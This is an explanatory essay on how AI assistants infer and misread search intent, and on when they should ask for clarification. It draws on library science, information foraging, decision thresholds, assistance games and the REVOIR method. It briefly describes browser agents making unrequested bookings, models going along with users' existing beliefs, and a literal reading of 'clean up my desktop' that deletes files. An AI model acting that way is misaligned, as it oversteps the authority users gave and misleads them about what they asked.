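# How AI assistants read and misread what people want when they search the web

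## What searchers want and how an AI assistant infers it

Search intent is what a person is trying to achieve by searching. People rarely state it. They type a few words, follow some links, ignore others and perhaps add a follow-up, and the system has to guess the rest. For most of the web's history, that guess mattered less because a search engine returned a list of links and the person chose among them. An AI assistant reads the pages, writes an answer and, in some products, fills in forms and presses buttons. Each of those steps depends on a guess about what the person wants.

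Someone who types "best time to visit Georgia" might mean the country in the Caucasus and be deciding whether a walking trip in June is feasible, which depends on things like snow on the high paths. An hour later, having read a little, they might be thinking about Armenia instead. The five words convey almost none of this, and "Georgia", the one word that conveys some of it, is also the name of an American state. The request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several goals and its words alone cannot show which one the person has.

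An assistant can misread this person in at least four ways. It can mistake the subject and describe spring in Savannah. It can identify the subject but miss the purpose, giving an overview of the seasons in Tbilisi that leaves out the mountains. It can keep following a goal that has since changed, and answer a later question about guesthouses with Georgian ones. And it can assume more authority than the person gave it, for example by booking a flight when they only asked for advice. In each case, the assistant acts on a goal the person does not have. An assistant that understands the question but gets the June rainfall wrong has made a factual error, which needs a different remedy.

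People notice some misreadings sooner than others. A reader can spot the mistake about Savannah within a line, and the charge for the flight shows up on a bank statement. The problem with the overview of Tbilisi may never be noticed, because the overview correctly answers a question very like the one the person had, and a reader who doesn't know that snow matters may be satisfied with it.

### Why people do not just say what they want

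Librarians dealt with this problem long before the web. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the librarian Robert Taylor described four levels a need passes through on its way to the reference desk. The visceral need is unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is a description in the person's head, probably a rambling one. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is the question adapted to what the person thinks the library's files can provide.

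The walker's visceral need might be restlessness about the summer. Their conscious need is a muddle of mountains, a free week in June and a friend's photographs. The formalized question is "are the high paths in Georgia clear by mid-June?" They type the compromised question, "best time to visit Georgia", because travel sites write pages for phrases like that. According to Taylor, a good reference librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious need behind it.

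When working back from a request to the need behind it, the most useful thing to learn is why the person wants the information. Taylor called this "probably the most critical" of the five kinds of information that librarians try to draw out, ahead of the subject, the person's background, the layout of the files and the sort of answer they would accept. People often cannot define what they want but can say what it is for. One inquirer asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to need material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the request became a search on rat repellents. One librarian told Taylor that putting the question in writing did not help much, because writing brings no feedback.

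Taylor had no quantitative evidence for any of this. The evidence came from taped interviews with specialist librarians, whose clients were unusually motivated and critical, and from the search diaries of about twenty students. The levels are best read as Taylor offered them, as convenient points along a continuum. Still, the last step is easy to recognise when watching a colleague compose a search query.

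In *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982), Belkin, Oddy and Brooks started from the premise that people cannot, even in principle, specify their information needs precisely, whereas Taylor's account allows that a patient enough librarian could always recover the exact need. They traced a need to an anomalous state of knowledge, which is a gap or inconsistency in what the person knows about a topic. To specify exactly what is missing, the person would already have to know a good deal of it. The walker who has never heard of snow lying late on the passes cannot ask about it. Belkin and colleagues therefore proposed a retrieval system that would start from people's descriptions of their problems and work out from those what was missing.

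Commercial search engines work from the query a person types. In 2002, Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* sorted queries by the goal behind them. A navigational query seeks a particular site, such as a bus company's. An informational query seeks something to read. A transactional query seeks a place to do something, such as shop or download a file. Broder used 3,190 responses to a 2001 pop-up survey on the search engine AltaVista, and 400 queries from a day of AltaVista's log, which Broder classified by inspection. In the survey, 24.5% of queries were navigational, an estimated 36% were transactional and an estimated 39% were informational. In the log, the shares were 20%, 30% and 48% respectively.

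Broder acknowledged that these figures are uncertain. Only about one in ten people answered the survey, and "informational" was whatever remained after the other two types. Broder also wrote that inferring intent from a query is "usually a wild guess". Even a correct guess at this level does little for the walker, whose query is informational whichever Georgia they mean and whatever they want to know about it. An assistant could classify the query correctly and still describe the wrong Georgia. The types are more useful for deciding what the assistant is allowed to do, since a request for something to read doesn't authorize a purchase. More recent accounts, some of them drawn from interviews with searchers, divide intent into finer categories.

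Broder also described how search engines were beginning to offer results for several possible meanings of a query. For "San Francisco", an engine might offer hotel reservations, a map and the weather side by side, and let the person pick. This is easy in a list of links, but harder to do in a single written answer without burying the part the person wanted.

In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) argued that what people want often changes during a real search. The classic model of information retrieval has one need, one query and one set of results. Even when researchers let users give feedback on the results, they used it to represent the same need better, and a user who changed their mind halfway through would have spoiled the experiment. Bates described searchers who pick up information a piece at a time, as one picks berries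 from scattered bushes, and each piece may change what they look for next. They also change their methods. In one survey that Bates cites, 69% of social scientists relied heavily on following footnotes, while more than 87% said they got references from abstracting journals occasionally at most.

Most of Bates's evidence concerns academics working with printed sources, and applying her account to everyone else is only a suggestion, but it fits the walker well. They read that the snow in Georgia may last into June, notice a lower route across the border, and now want to know about Armenia. At this point, what the assistant remembers of the conversation can mislead it as well as help. "June" and "walking" still apply, but "Georgia" may no longer apply or may be half of a comparison, and the next message may not make clear which.

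### Searching as foraging

Bates used berrypicking as a metaphor for searching. A few years later, *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995), by two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, adapted the mathematical models biologists use to explain how animals divide their time between looking for food and eating it. In information foraging theory, people weigh the information they expect to gain against the time and effort of getting it. They gather it from patches, which can be websites, pages of results or, nowadays, conversations with an assistant.

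The central quantity is the rate of gain. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canadian military intelligence, gives it as

R = G / (T_B + T_W)

where G is the total value of the information gained, T_B is the time spent between patches, finding the next one and getting there, and T_W is the time spent within them.

The formula leads to a rule for when to leave a patch. In an invented example, the walker needs 3 minutes to find a decent page, and reading it yields 3 units of useful information in the first minute, 2 in the second and half a unit in the third, as the page starts to repeat itself. Leaving after one minute gives 3 units in 4 minutes, or 0.75 a minute. Leaving after two gives 5 in 5, or 1 a minute, and leaving after three gives 5.5 in 6, or about 0.92. The walker should therefore leave after two minutes, because a third minute on the page would yield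 less than the average they can get by moving on. Biologists call the general result the marginal value theorem, which says that a forager should stay in a patch until its yield falls to the long-run average for the whole environment, travel time included.

When pages take less time to find, the best moment to leave each one comes sooner. If a searcher can find each page in 15 seconds, reading each for one minute yields 2.4 units of information a minute, while reading each for two minutes yields only 2.2. Anything that speeds up finding, including an AI assistant, therefore gives people a reason to read less of each page. This is efficient as long as they are finding the right pages, but it also leaves them less time to notice when they are not.

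Nobody thinks people actually do these calculations. Pirolli and Card said that their models describe what a good strategy would achieve, and that real people settle for good enough. Bryant reports experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people's decisions to switch tasks best fitted a rule that works like a clockwork toy. The toy runs down steadily, each success winds it up a little, and the person switches tasks when it stops.

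Foragers decide which patch to try by information scent, which is the link text, titles and summaries from which a searcher judges whether a source will serve their goal. Pirolli and Card held that value and relevance depend on the task and are not properties of a document. For example, a snow report for the Caucasus is very useful to the walker but useless to someone planning a wine tour in October.

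Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned this into a working computer model of how people move around the web. In their example the goal is to find medical treatments for cancer, and a link contains the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". The model scores the link by adding up how strongly each of its words is associated with each word of the goal:

scent = Σ_i Σ_j W_j · S_ji

Here i runs over the words of the goal and j over the words of the link. S_ji is the strength of the association between two words, which Fu and Pirolli estimated from how often they occur together in large collections of text. "Medical" and "patient" often do, so that pair adds a lot to the link's score. W_j is the attention a link word receives. It shrinks as the link gets longer, so a link doesn't score higher just because it has more words.

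The model uses scent both to choose links and to decide when to leave a page or a site. Fu and Pirolli tested a first version against detailed records of 8 people and a second against data from 74. The second version evaluated links one at a time and chose one that was good enough. It matched people's behaviour better than either the first version or a rival model based only on a link's position on the page.

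Every term in the sum contains a goal word, so a wrong goal changes the score of every link on every page. If the assistant mistakes a June walk in the Caucasus for a holiday near Atlanta, it ranks the snow report lower and the peach festival higher. It also leaves a site about Caucasian trails too early, because the site now seems to have nothing to offer. These errors all favor the wrong goal, so they don't cancel out as random errors might. In Pirolli and Card's account of what foragers choose to pursue, the best strategy ignores a class of low-value items altogether, however many there are, much as people ignore junk mail. An assistant with the wrong goal will therefore ignore snow reports even if it finds a hundred of them.

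This is an argument by analogy, since Fu and Pirolli were modelling people and today's assistants do not calculate scent with their formula. But any system that judges relevance against some representation of a goal will have the same problem. In their study, the experimenters set the tasks, so the model received the correct goal at the start, and Fu and Pirolli assumed that the goal stayed constant. SNIF-ACT can help explain how a person looks for snow reports, but it did not have to infer that the person wanted them or detect the switch to Armenia.

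Misreadings can erase an assistant's speed advantage. Unaided, the walker described earlier gains 5 units in 5 minutes, or 1 a minute. If an assistant delivers the same 5 units in 1.5 minutes but misreads 40% of requests, and a misread request yields nothing, the walker gains an average of 3 units every 1.5 minutes, or 2 a minute. If each misreading takes 3 more minutes to notice, that adds an average of 1.2 minutes to each request, and the rate falls to 3 / 2.7, or about 1.1 a minute. At 3.75 minutes per misreading, the rate is 1 a minute, the same as without the assistant.

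In this invented case, making misreadings easy to spot helps almost as much as halving their number. If the assistant misread half as often, 20% of the time, the rate would recover to about 1.9. If it misread as often as before but the walker noticed within half a minute, the rate would be nearly 1.8. An assistant might also ask before it answers, though that takes time too. These figures leave out misreadings that nobody notices. A walker might give up a perfectly good June trip because of the wrong answer, and the rate of gain would not measure that loss.

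### What an assistant has to go on

An assistant gets evidence of a searcher's intent through four channels. The query provides the least, for the reasons Taylor gave. But people write more when they expect a machine to cope with it. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) cites several studies in which prompts to generative AI were longer, more conversational and more like instructions than search queries were. A person who types "I want to walk in the Caucasus in June, is that too early?" has already given most of what Taylor's librarians had to draw out.

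In a conversation, the walker can give feedback by replying "I meant the country", which is called a repair. The assistant can also show what it has inferred by opening its answer with "For mountain walking in Georgia (the country) in June". Both are forms of intent manifestation, which means making intent visible, and the second is the easy way to shorten those three minutes.

The third channel is behaviour, which includes clicks, bookmarks, open tabs and time spent on a page. People leave this evidence without effort or intent, but it is hard to interpret. A bookmarked page on Armenian trails may mean that the plan has changed, or it could just as well be for a friend.

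The fourth channel is the delegated task, where the person hands over a job and waits. Taylor distinguished between commands and questions. A command asks for a specific item that the person has already decided will meet their need. Once the system delivers it, the process ends and the inquirer is, in Taylor's words, satisfied "by definition". A question is open to negotiation and may change as answers come in. Delegated tasks tend to look like commands, but there is often an underlying question.

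Current products combine these channels in different ways.

| Kind of assistant | What it usually has to go on | What it does | How it might misread the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary in search results | One query | Writes a short answer alongside the links | Summarises the seasons in the American state |
| Chat assistant with search | A query, follow-ups, sometimes earlier chats | Searches during a conversation and answers in it | Keeps recommending Georgia after the turn to Armenia |
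| Search agent | A task description | Runs many searches and reads pages by itself before answering | Returns a long, careful report on tourist seasons |
| Browser agent | A task, plus open pages and sometimes logged-in accounts | Clicks, types and completes tasks on websites | Books a guesthouse when asked to find prices |

Azzopardi and Roegiest mention Google and Bing as search services that supply retrieved material to a language model. Their examples of general assistants include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and their examples of agents include Grok's DeepSearch and Perplexity. These categories are loose, and one product may fit several.

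In the lower rows of the table, the person sees less of the search. Someone who gets a summary about Atlanta still has the links beside it, and a column of American hotels strongly suggests a mistake. But someone who delegates the search doesn't see the links the agent passed over, including any it rejected because it misunderstood the goal. By the time they get a finished report, the assistant has made dozens of judgements about relevance based on one reading of the request, and a browser agent may already have made a payment.

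### From foraging to farming

Azzopardi and Roegiest think foraging is becoming the wrong metaphor. They argue that people using generative AI put much more effort into shaping information within the interaction than into moving between other people's patches of information. They call this information farming, by analogy with the change from hunting and gathering to agriculture. The user picks a plot (a model or tool), plants a seed (a prompt) and tends the output by growing it (asking for more), pruning it (cutting it down), weeding it (removing errors and invented citations) and fertilizing it (adding their own documents). The user can also save a prompt that worked and reuse it.

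The argument rests mainly on comparing effort with yield. A forager who has finished one literature review must go from patch to patch again for the next, with about as much effort. A farmer can reuse the prompt or workflow, and an agent can do the growing unattended. Azzopardi and Roegiest conclude that farming is likely to yield more for less effort, and they hypothesise that it will increasingly replace foraging as the main way people deal with information. They still see the two as complementary, and foraging may remain more efficient for some tasks.

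Azzopardi and Roegiest wrote a perspectives paper and ran no experiment to test their hypothesis. They collect other people's studies, in which users hold long conversations with chatbots, ask for shorter answers, check citations and paste in material from elsewhere, and they show that each habit has a counterpart in farming. This shows that farming terms can describe what users do, but not that people are abandoning foraging or that their rate of gain is higher when they do. Foraging theory could also explain much of the same behaviour. Bryant's review describes what Pirolli and Card called enrichment, in which a forager alters a patch to make it more profitable, for example by adding keywords so that a search returns more relevant results. Revising a prompt looks much like this. Azzopardi and Roegiest's best reply would be that a farmer can produce information that did not exist before,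 which enrichment cannot do.

Azzopardi and Roegiest say that farming prompts lets people specify their needs more precisely than keywords do. Their example prompt asks for the laws of information retrieval in chronological order, each with a description, its author and cited examples of its use. That is a formalized need in Taylor's sense, written by experts in information retrieval. The walker has the harder problem Belkin describes. They can write as much as they like, but they don't know that they should mention snow. Revising the prompt several times might bring this out, or might only produce a more polished guide to the seasons in Tbilisi. Azzopardi and Roegiest raise a related worry that answers may mirror what people already believe, because users control the prompts and these systems tend to go along with them. Saved prompts add another risk, since a prompt written for Georgia and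 reused for Armenia still contains its old assumptions.

Weeding could take more effort than farming saves. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect it to take more effort than pruning, because the user has to find the errors before removing them. A misreading of what the user wanted is harder to find than a false citation, since every sentence of the answer may be true. To learn whether farming saves effort overall, someone would have to give people the same tasks with and without it, and include the time spent finding errors.

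## When an assistant should ask and when it should act

An assistant that receives the query "best time to visit Georgia" can answer for the country, answer for the American state, or ask which one the person means. Asking takes the person a few seconds and is a little irritating if they thought the answer was obvious. A wrong guess may waste a few seconds or ruin a holiday. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and how easily the person could correct it. Decision theory offers a way to weigh these factors.

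### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email and calendar software Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule an appointment or look at their calendar, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

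To choose between these, LookOut needed a utility for each outcome, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good that outcome is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

The expected utilities of acting, asking and doing nothing can each be drawn as a straight line against p, the probability that the user wants the action. The best choice at any value of p is the one with the highest line. Doing nothing is usually best when p is low, and acting is best when p is high. Asking tends to be best in between, because an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but having to answer a question before getting a wanted appointment is still a small nuisance. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and the other between asking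 and acting.

Some invented utilities show how this works. Acting scores 1 if the user wanted help and 0 if they didn't. Doing nothing scores 0.4 if they wanted help, since they can still open the calendar themselves, and 1 if they didn't. Asking scores 0.9 if they wanted help and 0.8 if they didn't. With these numbers, the program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and act when it is above 89%. If the user is concentrating on something else, and asking scores only 0.8 and 0.6, the program should ask only between 50% and 75%. If questions are irritating enough, the program should never ask, and should switch from doing nothing to acting at 62.5%.

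Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with circumstances. An unwanted action is worse for someone deep in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, so it can be lower. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. It could also do part of a task when it lacked the information to do all of it. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

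Horvitz collected data from several users on how long people look at a message before they want help with it. He argues well for the thresholds, but did not test them by comparing people's work with and without them. The thresholds also suit email better than search. LookOut only had to estimate whether the user had one particular goal. A search query can have many possible goals, so the assistant has to decide what to ask about as well as whether to ask. Someone who has just typed a question is also unlikely to be pleased if the assistant does nothing.

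### When both sides want the same thing and only one knows what it is

LookOut's calculation treats the user only as a source of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player. It defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possibilities, and the human knows that distribution too. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. In a search, the reward would be how well the answer serves the walker, and the assistant would try to maximise it without knowing exactly what the walker wants.

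The older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goal by watching what they do and assuming they pursue it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes themselves a quick cup of coffee doesn't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to accept a slightly worse result now if doing so teaches the robot more.

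In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, in any mix, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52, who slightly prefers paperclips, would make two paperclips if working alone. A robot that takes this at face value may conclude that the preference is strong and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this human, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each. This loses them 0.04 in the first round but gains them 3.2 in the second if the robot responds by making 50 of each.

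Searchers do something similar when they type a full sentence instead of keywords. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly before the game begins, and searchers and assistants have no such arrangement. Someone who has typed three-word searches for twenty years may keep doing so, and the assistant shouldn't conclude that the missing words didn't matter.

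Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current beliefs about the reward. Because it doesn't need to plan for every possible history of the game, the problem is exponentially easier, though often still too hard to solve exactly. This is a reason for an assistant to keep a running list of what the user might want, with a probability for each item.

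### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a procedure of this kind for assistants that run on language models. Earlier methods for getting models to ask questions generally assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant answered. REVOIR allows for the user replying that the answer was wrong.

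It begins by having a language model write several things the user might want, each as a sentence. The question-answering tests used five. The model is told to give interpretations that need different answers and to merge any that the same answer would satisfy. For the Georgia query, the list might include pleasant weather for sightseeing in Tbilisi, snow-free paths in the Caucasus and a mild week on the American coast.

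Next, REVOIR gives each candidate a weight. In principle the weights follow Bayes' rule:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · P(m_t | θ)

Here b_t(θ) is the belief, after the user's latest message m_t, that the user has intent θ. A candidate intent gains weight if someone who had it would have been likely to write that message. In practice, nobody can list every possible intent, and the probabilities that language models assign to text shift with things like typos and length. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR therefore has a model score each candidate from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

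To estimate the value of acting, it drafts an answer, has a model score the draft against each candidate, and takes the weighted average:

V(act) = Σ_n w_n · G(answer, θ_n) − C(answer)

where w_n is the weight of candidate n, G is the score and C is the cost to the user of reading the answer. A draft about Tbilisi would score well for the sightseer, badly for the walker and near zero for anyone going to Savannah.

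To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR drafts several questions and, for each one, simulates the reply that a user with each candidate intent would give. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights on the intents, drafts a new answer and scores that answer. The value of asking is the average of these scores minus a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the reply.

If the user can correct a bad answer, acting can also provide information. REVOIR therefore also simulates the corrections. It adds the expected value of the second attempt to the value of acting, minus a penalty for the effort of writing the correction, and asks a question only if asking is then worth more than acting. It looks just one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

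### The Georgia query in numbers

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the walker means the country and a 30% chance that they mean the state. A right answer scores 10 points, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point. The walker's reply shows which place they mean, so asking always scores 10 − 1 = 9. The score for acting without asking depends on what happens after a mistake.

| If the assistant guesses wrong | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
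|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends there | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 9 | Ask |
| The walker corrects it, at a cost of 1.5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1.5) = 9.55 | 9 | Act |
| It has made a booking that nobody can undo, at a cost of 20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 9 | Ask |

The assistant is equally unsure in all three cases. If mistakes are easy to correct, it should answer without asking, because 70% of the time its answer will need no correction. Asking becomes the better choice only if correcting a mistake would reduce the value of the result by more than about 3.3. For the booking, the assistant should ask even if it is 95% confident, because acting would then be worth 8.5, which is less than asking. It would need to be about 97% sure to book without asking.

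The second row is correct only if the walker notices every wrong answer. They would notice an answer about Savannah. But the same numbers could also apply when it is clear that the person means the country, and the assistant's estimate is a 70% chance that they want to go sightseeing and a 30% chance that they want to walk. A walker who gets the sightseer's answer may well accept it. If they notice only half of such mistakes, the value of acting falls from 9.55 to about 8.3, and asking becomes the better choice. Acting and asking have equal value when the walker notices about 78% of mistakes. An assistant that relies on corrections will therefore ask too little when users are least able to correct it.

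The version of REVOIR that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested on questions has this weakness. To save computation, it sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the weight of the most likely candidate. For the Georgia query that is 30%, which is also the chance that the best guess is wrong. Treating the two chances as equal amounts to assuming that users notice every mistake.

The assistant could also answer for both places. If the extra reading reduced the value to the walker by 0.5, this would be worth 9.5, which is better than asking and nearly as good as acting with corrections. In one of the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a user wanted to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from the 1947 film, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions. When Flash-Lite did more than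 minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Covering every interpretation works well if there are two and each needs a sentence. It would work badly for a walking itinerary, and it is no use for a booking.

### Why not just reduce uncertainty?

In many earlier methods, the assistant asks whichever question it expects to reduce uncertainty the most, and keeps asking until it is sure enough. These methods usually measure uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. A question's information gain is the amount by which it is expected to reduce entropy. This approach makes less sense when some of the uncertainty doesn't affect the answer.

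Suppose the assistant knows that the person means the country, and estimates a 20% chance that they plan to walk at high altitude and a 50% chance that they are travelling alone. Asking about altitude would yield about 0.72 bits of information and asking whether they are alone would yield 1 bit, so a method that maximises information gain would ask whether they are alone. But only the answer about altitude could change the recommended month, from May to August, so REVOIR would ask about altitude if it asked anything.

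Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that maximising information gain is a special case of their method, REVOIR, where the goal is certainty and asking questions carries no penalty. They also built a comparison method, REIGN, which penalises questions as REVOIR does but scores them by how much they reduce uncertainty rather than how much they improve the answer. A third method, entropy thresholding, keeps asking until uncertainty falls below a set level.

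They compared the methods on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and an answer for each meaning. One language model played the user and was given the intended meaning. Another scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a standard method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The budgets are the number of words users will read and write before REVOIR and REIGN apply any penalty.

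| Method | Questions per conversation, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
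| Rephrase the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The methods that ask differ little in score. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that it bothers the user less. With the smallest budget, it scored about the same as ReAct while asking half as many questions. REVOIR wasn't always the most accurate. A version of ReAct that drew 20 samples and took a majority vote reached 0.564 without corrections, though it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR ever did.

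The last two columns test whether a method asks fewer questions when users can correct it, since asking is then less useful. With the largest budget, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6, and corrections brought the total to only 3.9. With the smallest budget, its total rose slightly. The other methods generally asked at least as many questions as before and received corrections as well.

### Reasoning more and asking less

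A model that reasons more about an ambiguous request may be less likely to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, while its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. They saw similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Their explanation is that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether a question would help. GPT-5.4-mini's scores did not catch up with REVOIR's, which they should have done if the models were using that reasoning to work out the user's meaning and so had less need to ask. All three are small, cheap models, so this experiment can't show how the largest ones behave. Benchmarks that hide part of the user's goal measure the failure to ask across a wider range of models.

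### Household planning

In web search, the assistant often needs to learn several preferences at once, such as the walker's dates, budget and fitness. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' closest test of this used ADAPT, a benchmark set in a simulated kitchen. The assistant has to carry out tasks like preparing an omelet for breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and its score is the share of those preferences it satisfies.

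REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had no examples of and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen. A model trained specifically to ask good questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points.

Those figures are for a version of REVOIR that had profiles of other users to learn from. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, roughly the same as always asking, but asked an eleventh as many questions. So REVOIR seems to need fewer questions mostly because it chooses them well, while its lead over always asking seems to come from the example profiles. That should be encouraging for assistants that already know something about their users. But even the best version left more than 40% of preferences unmet, and it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking,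 whereas a real assistant could also ask partway through, such as when it found the oat milk had run out.

### How the simulated users differ from people

The users in both tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made one set of them inattentive, so that on 20% of turns they gave replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept its advantage, and in further tests with the smaller of two models, it did so even when most replies were like this.

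Nine people recruited at a university also checked the simulated users' judgments. Each person read conversations from the question-answering test, along with what the user had really meant, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They agreed in 64 of the 71 cases where it accepted the answer, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer.

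This disagreement affects how useful corrections are. In six cases, the person was satisfied with an answer that conflicted with the user's intended meaning, even though they had that meaning in front of them. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people playing a part may care less than people planning a holiday. Still, the simulated users seem to catch misreadings that people miss, so REVOIR's approach of acting first and waiting for a correction probably looks better in these tests than it would in use.

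### The assumptions behind the rule

REVOIR's calculation assumes that the user's true intent, or something close to it, is on the list of candidates. The weights always add up to 1, so if the list leaves out snow, all the weight goes to intents that have nothing to do with snow, and a wrong one may get a very high weight. The model can add candidates after each reply, so it could still add snow if the walker happens to mention mountains.

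The list also affects which questions seem worth asking. Taylor's librarians found it most useful to learn why a person wanted the information, because the reason was often one they hadn't guessed. REVOIR estimates a question's value from simulated replies, which all come from intents already on the list, so the estimate leaves out the chance of discovering an unlisted intent. "What will you be doing there?" might be the best question to ask the walker, but REVOIR would tend to rank it below one that distinguishes Tbilisi from Savannah.

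The calculation also requires known costs. In the question-answering tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured cost in words. With the smallest budget, a message from the assistant had no cost up to 100 words, and its cost then rose steadily to 1 at 200 words. This accounts for the effort of reading, but not for the annoyance of an obvious question or the price of a flight to the wrong continent. Their general framework can include such costs if someone supplies them. In the Georgia example, raising the cost of a question from 1 to 3 is enough to remove the case for asking, and nobody has measured which number is right for this walker. Experiments with searchers give some idea of how people react to questions, but the results aren't in units that fit easily into the formula. Horvitz let users set the numbers themselves, but few people are likely to know what value to assign to an unwanted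 dialog box.

The hardest assumption to defend is that people have a settled goal before they search. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the human's preferences at the start of the game and let the human observe them perfectly. A decade later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still models a human who knows the objective and shares the robot's starting beliefs about what that objective might be. REVOIR's simulated users likewise receive an intent at the start and keep it to the end. In the question-answering test, they are instructed to reply that a question is irrelevant if it goes beyond their background information.

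This leaves out two kinds of searcher from the previous section. Bates described people who change their minds as they read, and Bayes' rule adjusts to them slowly if the assistant assumes a fixed goal. Suppose the odds start even, and the walker sends three messages that are each four times as likely from someone going to Georgia as from someone going to Armenia. The odds in favor of Georgia are then 64 to 1. If the walker switches to Armenia and sends a message that is ten times as likely from someone going there, the odds are still 6.4 to 1 for Georgia, so the assistant remains 86% sure of a plan the walker has dropped. If the assistant had allowed a 10% chance that the goal changed between messages, it would now put Armenia ahead, at about 61%. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR had a model reread and rescore the whole conversation at each turn, which might let it notice a switch.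 But none of the simulated users changed their minds, so the tests can't show whether it does.

The other searcher, described by Belkin, can't say what they need because they don't know enough about the subject. Asking this walker whether they plan to go above 2,500 metres reveals a preference and also tells them that altitude matters. They may then form a preference on the spot or look at a map. In an assistance game, a question can teach the assistant about the human's goal but can't help the human work out what that goal should be. An assistant therefore has reason to ask someone who is still learning more questions than the formula recommends.

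The rule's main lesson, that an assistant should take more care when mistakes are serious or hard to notice, still holds when the probabilities are rough. The precise comparisons depend more on the assumptions. The difference between calculated values of 9.55 and 9 shouldn't count for much if the walker's goal might not be on the list.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Some companies that build assistants publish written instructions for them, though none publish numerical utilities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the version of 27 October 2025 covers most of the topics in this section. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, on topics such as teenage users and false premises, but the summaries mention no change to the rules on ambiguous requests.

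OpenAI wants its models to consider "the underlying intent and context" of an instruction as well as its literal wording. It warns against an assistant reading "clean up my desktop" too literally and deleting all the files. It also lets an assistant suggest ways to resolve a dispute with a colleague, but not message the colleague on its own initiative. By the same principle, an assistant could tell the walker about snow they hadn't asked about, but could not move their flight to July.

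For unclear requests, OpenAI recommends "a robust answer or a safe guess", with stated assumptions and clarifying questions "as appropriate". A robust answer holds up under several readings, like the answer that covers both Georgias. Stating the assumption, as in "Assuming you want to sightsee in the cities", makes a wrong guess easier to notice. In the worked example, guessing is worthwhile for that reason.

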